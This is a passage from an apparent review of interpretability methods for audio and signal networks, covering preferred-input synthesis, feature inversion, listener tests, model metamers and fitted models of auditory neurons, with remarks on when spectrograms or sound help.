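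Their second experiment had better controls. They generated 224 simple sounds from combinations of instrument, chord and key, and compared the reconstructions for sounds that differed in only one of these. Changing the key made the least difference overall, as one would expect of a network that recognises genres. Changing the instrument made the most difference in the first layer, but much less in the last.

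### Preferred inputs for audio networks

Two studies from 2017 applied activation maximisation to the intermediate filters of networks that take raw waveforms. *Sample-level Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms* optimised an input of 729 samples instead of the network's full 59,049, and plotted the resulting spectra, which were "still noisy". *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures* repeated this for music, speech and everyday scenes, and sorted each layer's spectra by their highest peak. The peaks followed a roughly logarithmic scale, and the network for music had more filters at low frequencies than the one for speech. Sorting makes any set of spectra look orderly, so only the spacing of the peaks is informative. The plots describe a layer reasonably well, but show little about any one filter beyond its main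 frequency.

In *Understanding a Deep Machine Listening Model through Feature Inversion*, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018) studied a network that detects singing in pop music. Its input is a spectrogram of 1.6 seconds of audio, with 115 frames and 80 frequency bands. For each layer, they trained a separate network to rebuild the input from that layer's activations. Reconstructions from the deepest convolutional layer still had the overtones and timing of the music. Those from the last hidden layer, which has only 64 units, lost both and had energy at high frequencies if the excerpt contained singing and at low frequencies if it didn't.

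Feature inversion shows what information a whole layer keeps, not which input activates one unit most. Mishra and colleagues explain that the reconstructions also tend towards an average of all the inputs that give the same activations. The high-frequency pattern may therefore be a blurred average of many sung excerpts, and the network might not respond to the pattern itself.

Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, then synthesised preferred inputs for the network's output. Their generator turned a code *z* of 128 random numbers into a spectrogram of pop music, and the search maximised

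f(G(z)) + λ log p(z),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of the code. The second term favours codes like the ones the generator saw in training.

Instead of choosing the settings by eye, they compared 50 synthetic spectrograms with the 50 real excerpts that activated the output most. With μ for the mean activation and *s* for the standard deviation, their measure simplifies to

D = (μ_real − μ_synthetic)² + (s_real − s_synthetic)².

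For example, if the real activations average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the synthetic ones average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the distance is 16 + 4 = 20. Among 27 combinations of settings, the best had a distance of 1.7 and the worst 1,558. The worst used ten times as many steps as the best and ten times the learning rate. It raised activations to as much as 78 and produced spectrograms with peaks about ten times as strong as in real music. Using a generator therefore doesn't guarantee realistic results, probably because a long search can reach codes unlike any the generator has learned to handle.

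An unrealistic input can produce a typical activation, so the measure has the same weakness that Schlegel and colleagues' engine signals exposed. It also favours short searches. The best setting changed the generator's first output only slightly, so much of each picture comes from the starting code.

With that setting, spectrograms that maximised the output had strong overtones, little bass and few drum hits. Those that minimised it had more bass and clearer drum hits. These differences make sense for a singing detector, but the researchers didn't try the method on an intermediate filter.

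### Can people recognise the sounds?

Mishra (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Machine Listening*, converted such spectrograms into sound with the Griffin-Lim algorithm and played them to 23 people. Five clips maximised the singing detector's output and five minimised it. On average, 79% of listeners heard vocal characteristics in the maximised clips, with or without instruments, and 76% heard only instruments in the minimised ones. Both sets of clips started from the same five codes, so the difference comes from the search and not from the generator.

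Yet listeners rated the clips "fairly unintelligible" on average, and hardly agreed about which ones were intelligible. They could often tell which of two categories a clip belonged to without recognising much else in it. The conversion to sound may be part of the reason, because merging frequencies into 80 bands loses detail and the phases are estimates. Playing listeners real excerpts that had been through the same conversion would show how much it contributes.

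Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence that sound isn't enough in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They adjusted waveforms directly, so they had no phases to estimate. They started from white noise and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations as a speech recording at a chosen layer of a speech network. Twenty people then had to choose from a list of 793 words to identify the one in the middle of each two-second clip.

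When the clips matched an early layer, people recognised many of the words. When they matched a late layer, recognition fell sharply and the clips sounded like noise, although the network still identified the words. This happened in both networks tested. Training the networks to resist adversarial examples made the clips more recognisable, especially when the training altered a spectrogram-like stage inside the network rather than the waveform. Even then, many clips from late layers remained unrecognisable.

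The method matches a whole layer's activations instead of maximising one unit's, so it doesn't measure how easily people can interpret preferred inputs. But matching a layer constrains the sound far more than maximising a single activation does, and people still couldn't recognise the result. A search for one filter's preferred sound can therefore end in noise even more easily.

### Preferred sounds of auditory neurons

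The clearest recent results come from neuroscience. In *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses*, Rançon, Masquelier and Cottereau (2025) fitted networks to recordings of auditory neurons in ferrets, rats and zebra finches. They compared 11 types of network on eight datasets. Each network receives a spectrogram and predicts how strongly a neuron responds at every moment. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one moment to the next, performed best.

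The search for a neuron's preferred sound started from a blank spectrogram and took 1,500 steps to maximise the neuron's predicted response at the end of the spectrogram. In one example, sound in a certain frequency band about 50 milliseconds earlier raised the response, while sound at about twice that frequency lowered it. Recurrent networks produced smooth patterns without any regulariser, but the transformer produced noisy ones.

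These patterns are easier to read than most preferred signals, partly because the search starts from a blank input, which leaves no random noise in the result. It also maximises the activation at one moment instead of an average, so the horizontal position of each patch shows its timing relative to that moment. Neuroscientists are already used to reading such pictures, because they have long described auditory neurons by maps of the frequencies and delays that excite or inhibit them. The first step of the search gives a similar map.

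The smoothness is weaker evidence about the neurons themselves, because it may come from the design of the model. Rançon and colleagues attribute it partly to the way recurrent networks link each moment to the previous one. The networks also start by combining neighbouring frequencies.

Some patterns extended much further into the past than expected. The predicted response of the stronger recurrent networks kept rising as the allowed sound length increased to one second, the longest tested in this way. In some networks, sounds more than two seconds old still affected the response. Networks with random weights didn't show this long memory, so it came from fitting the recordings.

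The study didn't play the patterns to animals, so it is still unknown whether the neurons share the model's preferences. The best type of network reached an average noise-corrected correlation of 0.51 with the recorded responses, so a sound that strongly activates the model may not have the same effect on the neuron. To test this, an experimenter would have to convert the spectrogram into a waveform before playing it. The method can also miss sounds that suppress a response only in certain contexts. Rançon and colleagues suggest repeating the search after silence, noise or animal calls to find them.

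### Audio networks since 2025

Recent work on speech and audio networks relies mostly on recorded sounds. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) measures how selective a unit is by counting how often it responds to each class of sound, such as barking or rain. It turns the counts into proportions *p* and computes the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. A unit that responds only to barking scores 0, and one that responds equally often to four classes scores 1.39.

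*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) names a unit by contrasting segments that activate it to at least 60% of its maximum with segments that reach at most 20%. Both cut-offs therefore depend on a single extreme value. If one loud click gives an activation of 10 and no other segment exceeds 5, the click is the only strong example.

*Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) has a useful control for loudness. It takes a unit's highest activation on a real clip and subtracts its highest activation on noise of the same length and about the same mean and variance. A unit that responds only to loudness should score near zero. The same comparison would work for engine vibration or EEG.

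Other studies use attribution. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) maps the parts of a spectrogram that matter at four depths of a convolutional network, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows a gradient map for one layer of an audio transformer. Sparse autoencoders are another option, but most features in *AudioSAE* were active in fewer than a tenth of the short frames, so the label of a whole clip may not describe the sound that activated them. *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026) describes networks that generate audio as largely unexamined.

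### When a change of form helps

A spectrogram or a sound is most useful to people who can already name what it contains. Musicians can name a kick drum or a held note, and sleep specialists can name a 12 Hz spindle. Engine vibration may also suit this approach if the sampling rate covers audible frequencies, because mechanics know what some faults sound like.

The length of a spectrogram's frames matters. Short frames, like short filters, separate frequencies poorly, while a one-second frame blurs the timing of a half-second spindle. It makes sense to try several lengths before deciding that a preferred input contains no recognisable event.

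Spectrograms and sound help much less with slow signals. Yoshimura's accelerometer windows each cover one second with 30 samples. A spectrogram frame of ten samples lasts a third of a second, which is too short for one cycle of a walk at two steps per second. Playing the window as sound doesn't help either, because a 2 Hz rhythm has to be played 100 times faster to become a 200 Hz tone, and the whole window then lasts a hundredth of a second. For a temperature that drifts over several hours, a plain plot is easier to read.

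Spectrograms and sound are also harder to use for recordings with many channels. The 151 sensors in the study by Kostas and colleagues would need 151 spectrograms, and mixing their signals into one sound would lose the location of each sensor. Separate spectrograms hide short delays between sensors, which an animated map of the head can show.
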